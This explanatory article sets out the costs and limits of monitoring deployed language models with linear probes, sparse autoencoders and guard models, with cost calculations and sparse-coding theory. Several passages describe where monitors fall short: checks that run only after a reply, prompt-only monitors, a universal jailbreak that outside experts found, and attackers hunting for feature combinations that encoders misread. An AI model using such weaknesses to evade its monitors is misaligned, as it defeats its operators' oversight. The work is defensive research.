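# Making interpretability cheap enough to run alongside deployed language models

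## How a running model can be read, and where the costs arise

Companies that offer language models to the public usually run automatic monitors alongside them. These monitors look for misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and for model failures, such as a deceptive answer. Most of them check the text that goes into and comes out of the model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, lets monitors also use the intermediate numbers that the model computes between prompt and reply. Reading those numbers on every request takes computation, memory and time, and the amount depends on which numbers the monitor uses and when it uses them.

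### What the model computes anyway

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using information from earlier tokens. A layer's output for one token is called an activation. Its length, the width $d$, is the same at every layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) monitored the open model Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. This model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each token produces about 655,000 numbers.

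*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the two phases of serving a request. First, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are already known, which suits a graphics processor (GPU) well. Then it generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Later tokens need two further vectors from each earlier token at each layer, the key and the value, so the server stores these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. For the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, this cache takes 800 KB per token and up to 1.6 GB for a single request of 2,048 tokens.

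On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, that model's weights fill about 65% of the space and the KV cache fills close to 30%. The activations take up little space because the server discards them almost immediately. During generation, the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Serving software therefore batches many requests together so that they share each fetch. The memory left for the KV cache limits the batch size, which in turn limits throughput, the number of tokens or requests the server handles per second.

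Reading a model's activations as it runs can take little extra compute. The model has to compute them anyway, so a monitor that uses one while it is still in GPU memory adds only its own arithmetic, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) points out. This advantage lasts only while the activation is in memory. At two bytes per number, saving every activation of Llama-3.3-70B for later study would take 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of a thousand tokens.

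### Three checks, from cheap to expensive

The cheapest common check is a linear probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on activations to predict a label such as "harmful". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea for networks that classify images. They trained a separate probe at each of many layers and compared the probes to thermometers placed around a system: the instruments take readings and never influence the network. For a yes-or-no label, the probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold:

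$$s_t = w^\top x_t + b, \qquad \text{flag if } \sigma(s_t) > \tau$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $w$ holds $d$ learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. The operator sets the threshold $\tau$. Raising it lowers the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases the probe flags) and raises the false negative rate (the share of harmful cases it misses). On Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with $d = 3{,}584$, one probe at one layer takes 3,584 multiplications and as many additions per token.

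A probe can fail even where the information is present, because it finds only what a weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file in hexadecimal code. The code contains the same information as the photograph, but it would not help a person standing in the savannah recognize a lion.

Nor does a probe's score come with a reason. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes some way towards supplying one. It rewrites the activation as a short list of active features out of many thousands, and people or other models can describe many of those features in words ("promotional offers", for instance). In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from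 them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses that design, with $4d$ features and at most 64 active per token.

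An SAE-based monitor needs only the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a weighted sum over the activation, as a probe does, so an encoder with 16,384 features takes as much computation as 16,384 probes. For Gemma-2-9B, this is about 59 million multiply-and-add steps per token at a single layer, according to *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026), which describes a system for running many small SAE-based monitors at once.

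Finally, a guard model is a separate language model that classifies the text of a request or a reply. It reuses nothing from the monitored model, so it has to run the text through its own layers and fill its own KV cache. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the work of the small model Gemma 3 4B at about 8 billion operations per token, or 4 billion multiply-and-add steps. That is about seventy times the work of the SAE encoder. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one guard model for prompts and another for replies, with a computational overhead of 23%. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a guard model as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. Developers still use guard models because a general language model performs better on inputs unlike those in the training data.

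### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives a score for every token, but the operator needs one decision per request. The simplest rules use the last token's score, the mean of all scores, or the maximum. The last token's score can reflect earlier tokens because its activation draws on them. A fourth rule averages the scores over a short moving window and takes the highest average.

Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, suspicious ones score +4, and the monitor flags anything above 0. One 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 20 suspicious tokens hidden in the middle. Another prompt of the same length is harmless but contains one stray word that scores +4.

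| Rule | Hidden harmful request | Harmless prompt, one stray word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1, missed | −1, passes |
| Mean | −0.9, missed | about −1, passes |
| Maximum | +4, flagged | +4, false alarm |
| Highest mean over 10 tokens | +4, flagged | −0.5, passes |

The moving window does best here because the example suits it. McKenzie and colleagues used probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They found that the plain mean was among the best rules and that using the last token was consistently poor. They suspect that such a judgement often depends on the whole conversation, which a maximum over a few tokens cannot capture.

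The rules also differ in how much the server must store while it generates a reply. It stores one number per request for a maximum, but a buffer of recent scores for a window. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe with a 16-token window, but in live use they replace it with a running average, $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$, which, like the maximum, needs only one stored number.

### Four costs, and three ways to cut them

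The step counts above measure only arithmetic, but monitoring also uses memory, which can matter more. A full 16,384-feature encoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9B occupies about 118 MB in Spanioli and David's accounting. Developers usually train an SAE for one layer, so covering all 42 layers would take close to 5 GB. The 40 GB card in Kwon and colleagues' example has about 12 GB for its KV cache, enough for seven full-length requests. Using 5 GB of that space for encoders would reduce the number of requests from seven to four.

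Latency is the delay the user notices, both before the first token and between later ones. It depends on memory traffic as well as arithmetic. The GPU is often waiting for memory during generation, so a few thousand extra multiplications may add almost no delay. A large encoder can add more, because the GPU also has to fetch the encoder's weights.

The remaining cost comes before the service starts, from collecting labelled examples and training the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write and label their training examples. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts for several of their datasets and trained most of their probes from 100 different random starting points. Training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens raised their training cost 22-fold. SAEs need far more training. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion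 tokens of activations from GPT-4. Even that cost may be small when spread over billions of requests. But a probe or an SAE fits the activations of one particular model, so it has to be retrained when the developer replaces that model, whereas a guard model can be kept because it works from text.

Much of the research on reducing the compute needed for monitoring shifts work from the individual request to this one-off stage. *Amortisation* means training a fast model to predict, in one pass, a result that would otherwise need a slow computation for each input. The SAE encoder is an example. To find 64 features that together reproduce an activation, a program could search the whole dictionary for the best-fitting feature, subtract it, and repeat until it had done this 64 times for each token. The encoder is trained to estimate the result in one pass.

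*Pruning* removes the parts that a check does not need. Spanioli and David's smallest monitors keep an average of 3.8 features out of 16,384, which reduces the arithmetic from 59 million steps per token to about 14,000. *Distillation* trains a small check to reproduce the judgements of a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe in this way from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. If the classifier gives an exchange a 0.8 probability of being harmful, the probe's training target for that exchange is 0.8. After training, the probe runs without the classifier.

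### Before the reply or after it

Coverage is the share of requests, tokens, layers and kinds of behaviour that a monitor examines. Increasing it adds latency whenever the check has to finish before the user can see the reply.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and a reply is 600 tokens long (the figures are again invented). Without a monitor, the user starts reading at once and has the full text after 12 seconds. The operator then adds a guard model that needs the finished reply and one second to judge it. If the guard model has to approve the reply before it is shown, the user looks at an empty screen for 13 seconds. If it runs afterwards, the user notices no delay, and the operator could take a minute to examine every layer and test for twenty kinds of misuse. But by then a harmful answer has already reached the user. The operator can still close the account or alert an investigator,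 but cannot take the answer back. Running the check later also takes as much computation as running it before the reply is shown.

A check that runs while the model writes its reply falls between these two. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers score the text as it appears, and a single flag blocks everything that follows. The drawback is that the classifier has to judge an unfinished reply, and a harmless opening may still lead to harmful text. Kramár and colleagues studied monitors that read only the prompt. Such a monitor can stop a request before the model starts to answer, but it doesn't check the answer.

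### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Claims that monitoring takes little compute rest on different kinds of evidence. A *calculation* works out operations or bytes from the dimensions of a model. The result is exact for what it includes, but its value as evidence depends heavily on what it omits. McKenzie and colleagues' figure of a millionfold saving, for example, assumes that the activations take no extra compute and excludes all training. It also does not give the delay in seconds.

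*Theory* can establish results that hold for every possible monitor of a given type. If two examples with opposite labels activate exactly the same selected features, no classifier that uses only those features can get both right, however large it is. Spanioli and David use this argument to explain the limits of very small feature sets. Experiments are needed to measure how often such collisions happen. In their test on sad tweets, 95% of the examples had the same active features as an example with the opposite label when the monitor kept eight features, compared with 0.2% when it kept 128.

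*Benchmark experiments* compare monitors on the same labelled data, which makes them the best guide to relative accuracy. But they don't reliably predict how many alarms a monitor will raise in practice. Half the examples in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets are high-stakes, whereas serious misuse of a public service is rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate raises 9,999 false alarms and at most 100 real ones.

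In a *stress test*, researchers deliberately change the inputs or attack the monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones and on disguised attacks. A failure proves that a weakness exists, but a pass shows only that the monitor withstood the attacks that were tried. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' trials, the paid attackers found no single method that unlocked detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. Experts outside the bounty programme later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

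*Measurements in serving software* replace estimates of overhead with observed values for particular hardware and a particular load. They don't require a working monitor. For layers where no trained classifier was available, Spanioli and David filled the comparison monitors with random weights, which take as long to run as trained ones, so the results don't measure accuracy.

*Deployment reports* come closest to answering an operator's question. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a system processes live requests without acting on its verdicts. This shows how often the monitor would interrupt users and how much computation it takes, but not its false negative rate, because nobody has labelled the millions of exchanges it did not flag. The figures usually come from the company that built the system,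 and outsiders seldom have the traffic needed to check them.

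## Cost calculations: what each check adds per token

An operator can estimate how much arithmetic a check requires before building it, because the total depends only on the dimensions of the model and the check. The counts below treat each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Each weight in a check therefore adds two operations per token, since the server multiplies a number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum.

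### Linear probes and guard models

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. If it uses activations from $L$ layers of width $d$, its cost per token is

$$C_{\text{probe}} = 2Ld$$

Cunningham and colleagues applied this formula to an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They assumed 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. The same reasoning gives $2N$ operations for a guard model with $N$ weights, or 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B. On these figures, the guard model does roughly 21,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe.

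They assumed the wrong dimensions for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to the architecture printed in Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025). The 46 layers they assumed match the older Gemma 2 27B, described in Google's *Gemma 2* (2024). With the right dimensions, the probe takes about 667,000 operations.

The guard model's figure is a little high. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.9 billion weights for the language part of the 4B model, but 675 million of them form the embedding table, where the model looks up each incoming token without doing any arithmetic. Leaving the table out gives 6.4 billion operations. Both corrections leave the conclusion unchanged, since the guard model still does about 9,600 times as much arithmetic as the probe.

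McKenzie and colleagues arrived at a much larger ratio, about a million to one. Most of the difference comes from their probe using only one layer. They also compared it with guard models of around 8 billion weights, twice the size of Gemma 3 4B. Their count of 16,384 operations per token for their best probe is too low. That is $2d$ for Llama-3.3-70B, which covers one learned vector, but this is an attention probe with two, one that scores each token for harm and another that sets how much weight the token gets. Two vectors take $4d$ operations, which brings the ratio down to about half a million.

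An attention probe looks as if it should cost more than that during generation. Its token weights have to sum to one, so each new token changes the weight of every earlier one. Kramár and colleagues show that the server can avoid recomputing them. Call the new token's harm score $s_{n+1}$ and its relevance score $r_{n+1}$. The server keeps a running total $Z$ and a running average $A$, and updates them as follows:

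$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{r_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{r_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(s_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Updating the average with each new token gives exactly the same result as recalculating it from the first token, and the server stores two numbers however long the conversation gets. Kramár and colleagues' own probes need more computation because they first pass each activation through a small neural network. A first layer with 100 units takes as much arithmetic as 100 linear probes.

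The $2N$ rule for guard models leaves out attention, the part of the model that looks back at earlier tokens. McKenzie and colleagues' fuller formula for the Llama models, per token in a text of $S$ tokens, is

$$C_{\text{guard}} = 2N + 2LdS$$

They dropped the second term because none of their texts exceeded 4,000 tokens. At that length it adds about 4% for Llama-3.3-70B, but it grows with the text and equals the first term by about 107,000 tokens. It grows more slowly for Gemma 3 models, since five out of every six layers attend to at most 1,024 tokens. An all-layer probe takes $2Ld$ operations per token, so it adds about as much arithmetic to each token as making the conversation one token longer.

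An option in between is to put the question to the monitored model itself. Pasting the conversation into a new prompt makes the model process all of it again, but if the operator adds a 50-token question to the end of a 1,000-token conversation, the server can reuse the KV cache and process only the 50 new tokens, about a twentieth of the work. McKenzie and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test its effect on accuracy.

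### Sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B

An SAE encoder with $m$ features multiplies the $d$-dimensional activation by an $m \times d$ weight matrix, which takes $md$ multiplications and as many additions per token at each layer. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with $m = 16{,}384$ and $d = 3{,}584$, this is the 59 million multiplications per token mentioned earlier. At two bytes per weight, the encoder occupies 112 MiB. Encoders for all 42 layers need about 2.5 billion multiplications per token and 4.6 GiB of memory.

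The 42 encoders add about 30% to the model's own arithmetic. *Gemma 2* reports that the 9B model has 8.32 billion weights outside the embedding table, and the model uses each of them once per token. The model also multiplies by the embedding table when it chooses the next token, and counting that step lowers the increase to 27%.

| Check on Gemma-2-9B | Multiplications per token | Memory for weights | Share of the model's own multiplications |
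|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 3,584 | 7 KiB | under 0.001% |
| Four selected SAE features | 14,336 | 28 KiB | under 0.001% |
| Linear probe, all 42 layers | 150,528 | 294 KiB | 0.002% |
| 265 selected SAE features | 950,000 | 1.8 MiB | 0.01% |
| Full encoder, one layer | 58.7 million | 112 MiB | 0.7% |
| Full encoders, all 42 layers | 2.5 billion | 4.6 GiB | 30% |
| Guard model, Gemma 3 4B | 3.2 billion | 7.5 GiB | 39% |

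In the last two rows, running every encoder takes about three quarters as much arithmetic as running a separate guard model, even though the encoders reuse activations that the deployed model has already computed. Reuse avoids the arithmetic of producing those activations, but a large enough check can still require a lot of its own.

The savings come from computing fewer features. A classifier trained on all 16,384 features usually gives most of them a weight of zero, so those don't have to be computed. In Spanioli and David's comparison, the standard SAE-based classifier used 265 features on average, and their GateWatch monitors use about four. Several monitors can also share a feature, so the total computation depends on how many different features they use between them. A thousand monitors with four features each, none shared, would take 14.3 million multiplications per token, about a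 quarter of what one full encoder takes.

This shortcut does not work for every SAE. The ones that Spanioli and David used give each feature its own threshold, so the server can check whether a feature is active without computing any others. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ largest features, so the server has to compute all of them to find which are active. The shortcut also requires the operator to choose the features in advance. Searching last month's traffic for a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of requires the full encoder, or at least a way to run it later.

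### When a probe recovers its one-off cost

These counts cover a check that already exists. A probe also needs labelled examples and training, whereas a guard model that works from written instructions can start at once. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of the probe, $g$ the cost of running the guard model on one request and $p$ the cost of running the probe on it. The operator breaks even after

$$n = \frac{F}{g - p} \text{ requests}$$

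Published figures give a rough idea of $F$. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 labelled examples, and McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their project, including failed experiments. Suppose experts charge $10 per label and a guard model costs 10 cents per million tokens (both prices are invented). The labels then cost $31,750, which brings the total to about $38,750. If a request averages 1,000 tokens, the guard model costs $0.0001 per request, and the probe's running cost is too small to matter.

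The operator breaks even after 387.5 million requests. A service with 10 million requests a day saves $1,000 a day and breaks even in 39 days. A service with 100,000 requests a day saves $10 a day and needs more than ten years, by which time the operator will have replaced the model many times. For a small service, the guard model is cheaper even though it does thousands of times as much arithmetic.

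Several of these assumptions could change the answer:

- **Retraining.** A new model needs a new probe, but the labels belong to the text and the operator can use them again. McKenzie and colleagues' probes took up to two hours to train on one A100 GPU. If the old method still works, retraining might cost a few dollars, which even the small service saves in a day.
- **The alternative.** A guard model may need training too. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight guard model in about two hours on one H100, a faster GPU, using the same labelled data as the probes. The one-off costs are then similar, and the probe is cheaper almost from the start.
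- **Long prompts.** Kramár and colleagues' 22-fold increase in training cost would raise the $7,000 to $154,000. The large service would then need 186 days to break even.
- **Errors.** Suppose the probe flags one more harmless request in every thousand than the guard model does, and each false alarm costs 10 cents to resolve. That comes to $0.0001 per request, which cancels the whole saving.

The last of these probably matters most. Computing a verdict takes so little compute that a small difference in accuracy can matter more. An operator can reduce mistakes by sending only the cases the probe finds suspicious to a guard model, though this gives up a little of the saving.

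### Why operation counts mislead

During generation, GPUs spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so a check's running time can depend more on how many bytes it moves than on how many operations it performs.

Take the last two rows of the table again, for a reply of 600 tokens. A guard model that runs once the reply is finished can process all 600 tokens in parallel, so the GPU fetches its 8 GB of weights roughly once. The encoders run while the model is writing, and the GPU has to fetch their 4.9 GB again for every new token. Over the whole reply that is about 3,000 GB. If the server generates 64 replies together, they share each fetch, and each reply's part falls to 46 GB. The encoders do about a quarter less arithmetic than the guard model but move nearly six times as many bytes of weights. (A guard model that scores the reply token by token loses this advantage.)

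Operation counts also predict the running time of very small checks poorly, because starting any job on a GPU takes a fixed amount of time. Spanioli and David timed sets of small neural-network classifiers on an A100. For a single request, 50 classifiers took 165 microseconds and 200 took 154, despite needing four times the arithmetic. With 1,024 requests at once, going from 50 to 200 classifiers raised the time from 495 to 1,623 microseconds, which is much closer to the fourfold increase in arithmetic.

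A check's results also take up memory. All 42 encoders together produce 688,128 feature values per token. Spanioli and David's server processes up to 8,192 tokens in one step, and holding every feature value for that many tokens takes about 10 GiB. They left the version that holds every value out of their comparison because it didn't fit in memory alongside everything else.

Moving a linear probe to another machine to free the GPU for users is usually not worthwhile. The activations from $L$ layers take up $2Ld$ bytes per token at two bytes per number, and the probe performs $2Ld$ operations on them, so the server would have to send a byte for every operation it avoids. For 8,192 tokens of Gemma-2-9B, the activations from all 42 layers take up about 2.5 GB. Sending them over a 25 GB per second connection takes a tenth of a second, while a GPU that reads its own memory at 2,000 GB per second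 can go through them in just over a millisecond (both speeds are illustrative). Spanioli and David found that even keeping the activations on the same GPU until the last layer finished lowered throughput by 7.2%, before any probe had run. The server can avoid most of this loss by adding each layer's contribution to the probe's score as soon as that layer finishes.

The same problem explains why long prompts made training so expensive for Kramár and colleagues. The probe's arithmetic per token doesn't depend on prompt length, but the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's TPU chips. The team had to keep swapping data between the chips and the host machines, and they attribute the 22-fold increase to this. For shorter prompts, they recommend saving the activations to disk once and reusing them for each new probe design, which is practical because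 their probes use a single layer. On Gemma-2-9B, one layer's activations take 7 KB per token and all 42 layers' take 301 KB, so for an all-layer probe it can be cheaper to run the model again than to store the activations.

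## Theory: what is lost when one pass replaces a search for features

Sparse coding is a slow search through a fixed dictionary of feature directions for the few features, and their strengths, that best rebuild an activation. An SAE encoder replaces this search with a one-pass estimate, which can include features that are absent or leave out ones that are present.

### Sparse coding, one round at a time

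Write the dictionary as a matrix $D$, with one column of length 1 for each feature. (This is the SAE's decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ under a shorter name.) For an activation $x$, sparse coding looks for the strengths $z$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

This objective is nearly the same as the one used to train SAEs, and its second term pushes most strengths to exactly zero. But SAE training adjusts an encoder and a dictionary over billions of activations. Here the dictionary stays fixed, and the solver works on one activation at a time.

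Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe a popular solver, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA). It sets all strengths to zero and then repeats one update:

$$z \leftarrow h_{\lambda/L}\left(z + \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (x - Dz)\right)$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Rebuild the activation from the current strengths and subtract the result from $x$. The remainder is the part that the features don't yet explain.
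2. Score every feature by how well its direction matches the remainder.
3. Add $1/L$ of each score to that feature's strength. The constant $L$ has to exceed the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, which keeps the steps small enough for the strengths to settle.
4. Move every strength towards zero by $\lambda/L$, and set it to zero if it would cross over. This is the function $h$.

As a small invented example, take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of two features, "chemistry" at $(1, 0)$ and "explosives" at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.8. A school chemistry question produces the activation $(1, 0)$, so chemistry is active at strength 1 and explosives is absent. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, ISTA gives:

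| Round | Chemistry | Explosives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.649 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.884 | 0.005 |
| 21 | 0.890 | 0 |

After the first round, both features look active because both directions resemble the activation. In the second round, the solver rebuilds $(0.73, 0.21)$, leaving a remainder of $(0.27, -0.21)$. Chemistry scores 0.27 against this remainder and explosives only 0.09. Half of 0.09 is less than the 0.05 that the shrinkage step subtracts, so explosives starts to shrink and reaches zero by round 21. Once chemistry accounts for the activation, explosives is no longer needed to reconstruct it, which researchers call *explaining away*. Chemistry settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because of the penalty.

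### One round with trained weights

Since the strengths start at zero, ISTA's first round reduces to $h(D^\top x / L)$, a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. An SAE encoder has the same form but runs only one round, with a trained matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ in place of $D^\top / L$ and a bias that sets the threshold. With $D^\top$ as its weights and a threshold of 0.1, the encoder gives chemistry 0.9 and explosives 0.7, so the chemistry question sets off a false alarm.

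Training can improve on those weights. In *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2010, written in 2008), Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun sped up sparse coding for images by training a one-pass predictor. Gregor and LeCun found its estimates crude and saw the same flaw as in the chemistry example. When two filters are similar, a one-pass encoder turns both on because neither output can influence the other.

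Gregor and LeCun's remedy, learned ISTA or LISTA, keeps ISTA's structure but runs a small fixed number of rounds and learns the matrices. They trained it on inputs paired with exact codes from a slow solver. On image patches of 10 by 10 pixels with 400 features, a one-pass encoder with the best-known simple threshold had a squared error of 4.82. One extra round cut this to 2.45, and seven cut it to 1.62. FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, needed 35 rounds to match LISTA with one. Gregor and LeCun explain that this saving is possible because LISTA only has to work on inputs that resemble its training data, whereas ISTA works on any input.

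SAE training is harder in one respect, because the encoder has no exact codes as training targets and must be learned together with the dictionary from reconstruction error alone.

### Why training cannot remove every error

In the chemistry example, a trained encoder can avoid the false alarm by giving explosives the weights $(0, 5/3)$. The chemistry direction then scores 0 and the explosives direction scores 1. This works because the example has only as many features as dimensions. Language models appear to store many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, so such weights may not exist for them.

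Suppose there is a third feature, "weapons", at $(0, 1)$, and only one of the three is active at a time. The search still gets every case right, provided the strength exceeds $\lambda$. No one-pass encoder can do so if strengths vary without limit. The explosives score must not rise with the strength of chemistry or weapons, or a strong enough activation of either would trigger it. But the explosives direction is 0.8 of chemistry plus 0.6 of weapons, so a score that rises with neither can't rise with explosives. The best compromise is the weights $(1, 1)$, which give a score of 1.4 per unit of explosives and 1 per unit of either of the others. This works while strengths vary by less than a factor of 1.4. Beyond that, no threshold separates explosives from the other two, since chemistry at strength 1.5, for example, scores higher than explosives at strength 1.

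O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general result of this kind. An encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must fail on some sparse codes, even when a search could in principle recover every code. The proof assumes that at most $K \ge 2$ of $N$ features are active, and that a linear map compresses them into $M$ dimensions, where $K \log(N/K) \le M < N$. It also assumes that the compression roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, which is why a search could recover them. The *amortisation gap* is the shortfall between the encoder's codes and the best ones.

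The proof uses $N$ inputs, each with a different single feature active. The encoder's scores for these inputs, before the nonlinearity, form an $N \times N$ table. For the encoder to be correct, each diagonal score must equal its feature's strength, and every other score must be zero or less. When two features are active together, their scores add up, so feature 1 keeps its correct strength only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so all the off-diagonal scores must be zero. Such a table has rank $N$, but its rank cannot exceed $M$ because the scores come from activations with only $M$ dimensions.

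This standard is strict because it requires a single pass to recover exact strengths for every possible combination of features. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder identifies the active features of most randomly drawn codes, if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem also does not estimate how often errors occur.

### How large is the gap in experiments?

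To measure this loss, O'Neill and colleagues generated synthetic data with known features, mostly 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered feature strengths, where 1 is perfect. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the hidden layer helped only slightly, while full sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods.

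Whether the extra compute is minimal, as they describe it, depends on how it is counted. They compare total arithmetic over a whole experiment, and on that measure encoders with a hidden layer overtook the SAE at about the same total whatever their width. For an operator, the compute per token matters, because the encoder has to run on every token. In their test on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the larger encoder had 8,448 hidden units and 16,896 features, which takes about 149 million multiplications per token, compared with 13 million for the SAE encoder. GPT-2 Small itself has about 124 million weights.

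The larger encoder produced features that were easier to describe than the SAE's. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the tokens that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which other examples would activate it. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for the SAE. A 100-step search also scored about 0.6 and rebuilt the activations slightly less well than the SAE, which the team attributes to poor tuning. The GPT-2 result therefore favours a bigger one-pass encoder over a search. It can't show whether the features were right, since nobody knows GPT-2's true features.

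Later work attributes much of the error to the dictionary rather than the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with O'Neill's study, tested FISTA on synthetic data with different dictionaries. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true codes, even with 10,000 features. With a dictionary taken from a trained SAE, the correlation was about 0.15 to 0.4, generally little better than with the SAE's own encoder. Many of the SAE's directions were wrong, and a search cannot correct them. A dictionary learned by alternating between search and dictionary updates did much better with up to a few hundred features, but its score also fell to about 0.3 at 10,000.

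The errors included many false features. When 10 of 5,000 features were active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120, of which roughly one was correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% were correct. These rates probably overstate the problem for real SAEs, because the main runs used only about 5,000 training examples. But in runs with 100 features, the SAEs improved little or got worse as the training set grew to 100,000 examples.

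Extra rounds do not reliably help on real activations either. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The loss rose by 0.10 with a one-pass TopK encoder, by 0.04 with a 32-step greedy search, and by 0.13 with another iterative encoder that used as much computation as the greedy search.

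### What a monitor loses

A monitor has a weaker requirement than the one in O'Neill's theorem. It only has to score active features above the threshold and absent ones below it, so giving the chemistry feature a strength of 0.9 instead of 1 changes no flags.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if $k$ of $m$ features can be active at once, reading every combination correctly with weighted sums takes at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions. Searching for the active features takes only about $k \log \frac{m}{k}$. The higher requirement still applies when reading yes-or-no flags with a threshold. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate the two requirements at about 20,000 and 920 dimensions, leaving out constant factors. Gemma-2-9B's width of 3,584 lies between them.

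Vompa replies that ordinary inputs are not worst cases. If feature directions are random, then for any given set of active features, the number of dimensions needed for reliable flags grows in proportion to $k \log m$. The same assumption gives a rough false positive rate. Suppose 64 features are active at strength 1 in Gemma-2-9B and the threshold is 0.5. Each active feature adds a random overlap of about 0.017 to an absent feature's score, and since positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, 64 of them typically add up to about 0.13. The total exceeds 0.5 for about one token in 11,000. If one token is enough to flag a conversation and the errors are independent, that feature alone would trigger a false alarm in about 9% of harmless 1,000-token conversations.

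Real feature directions are not random. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December" as features that can have similar directions, and a harmful topic may well be similarly close to a harmless one. An attacker can also look for the combinations that the encoder gets wrong, so the worst case matters again.

A classifier that uses several features can correct some of these errors. In the two-feature example, the one-pass encoder gave chemistry 0.9 and explosives 0.7. A classifier that subtracts 0.8 times the chemistry strength from the explosives strength gets −0.02 and raises no alarm. If explosives alone is active at strength 1, the encoder gives chemistry 0.7 and explosives 0.9, so the classifier gets 0.34 and raises an alarm. The correction depends on the chemistry feature, so an operator who prunes the monitor down to the explosives feature brings the false alarm back. With or without the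 correction, the list of active features that an investigator sees would include explosives.

Errors on unfamiliar combinations of features are harder to correct. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) did not settle how well sparse coding works on inputs that differ from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with three features. They trained an SAE on two of the three possible pairs and tested it on the third. A larger encoder recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly but mapped the new pair onto combinations from training. This matters for misuse monitoring because a harmful request may combine familiar topics in an unfamiliar way.
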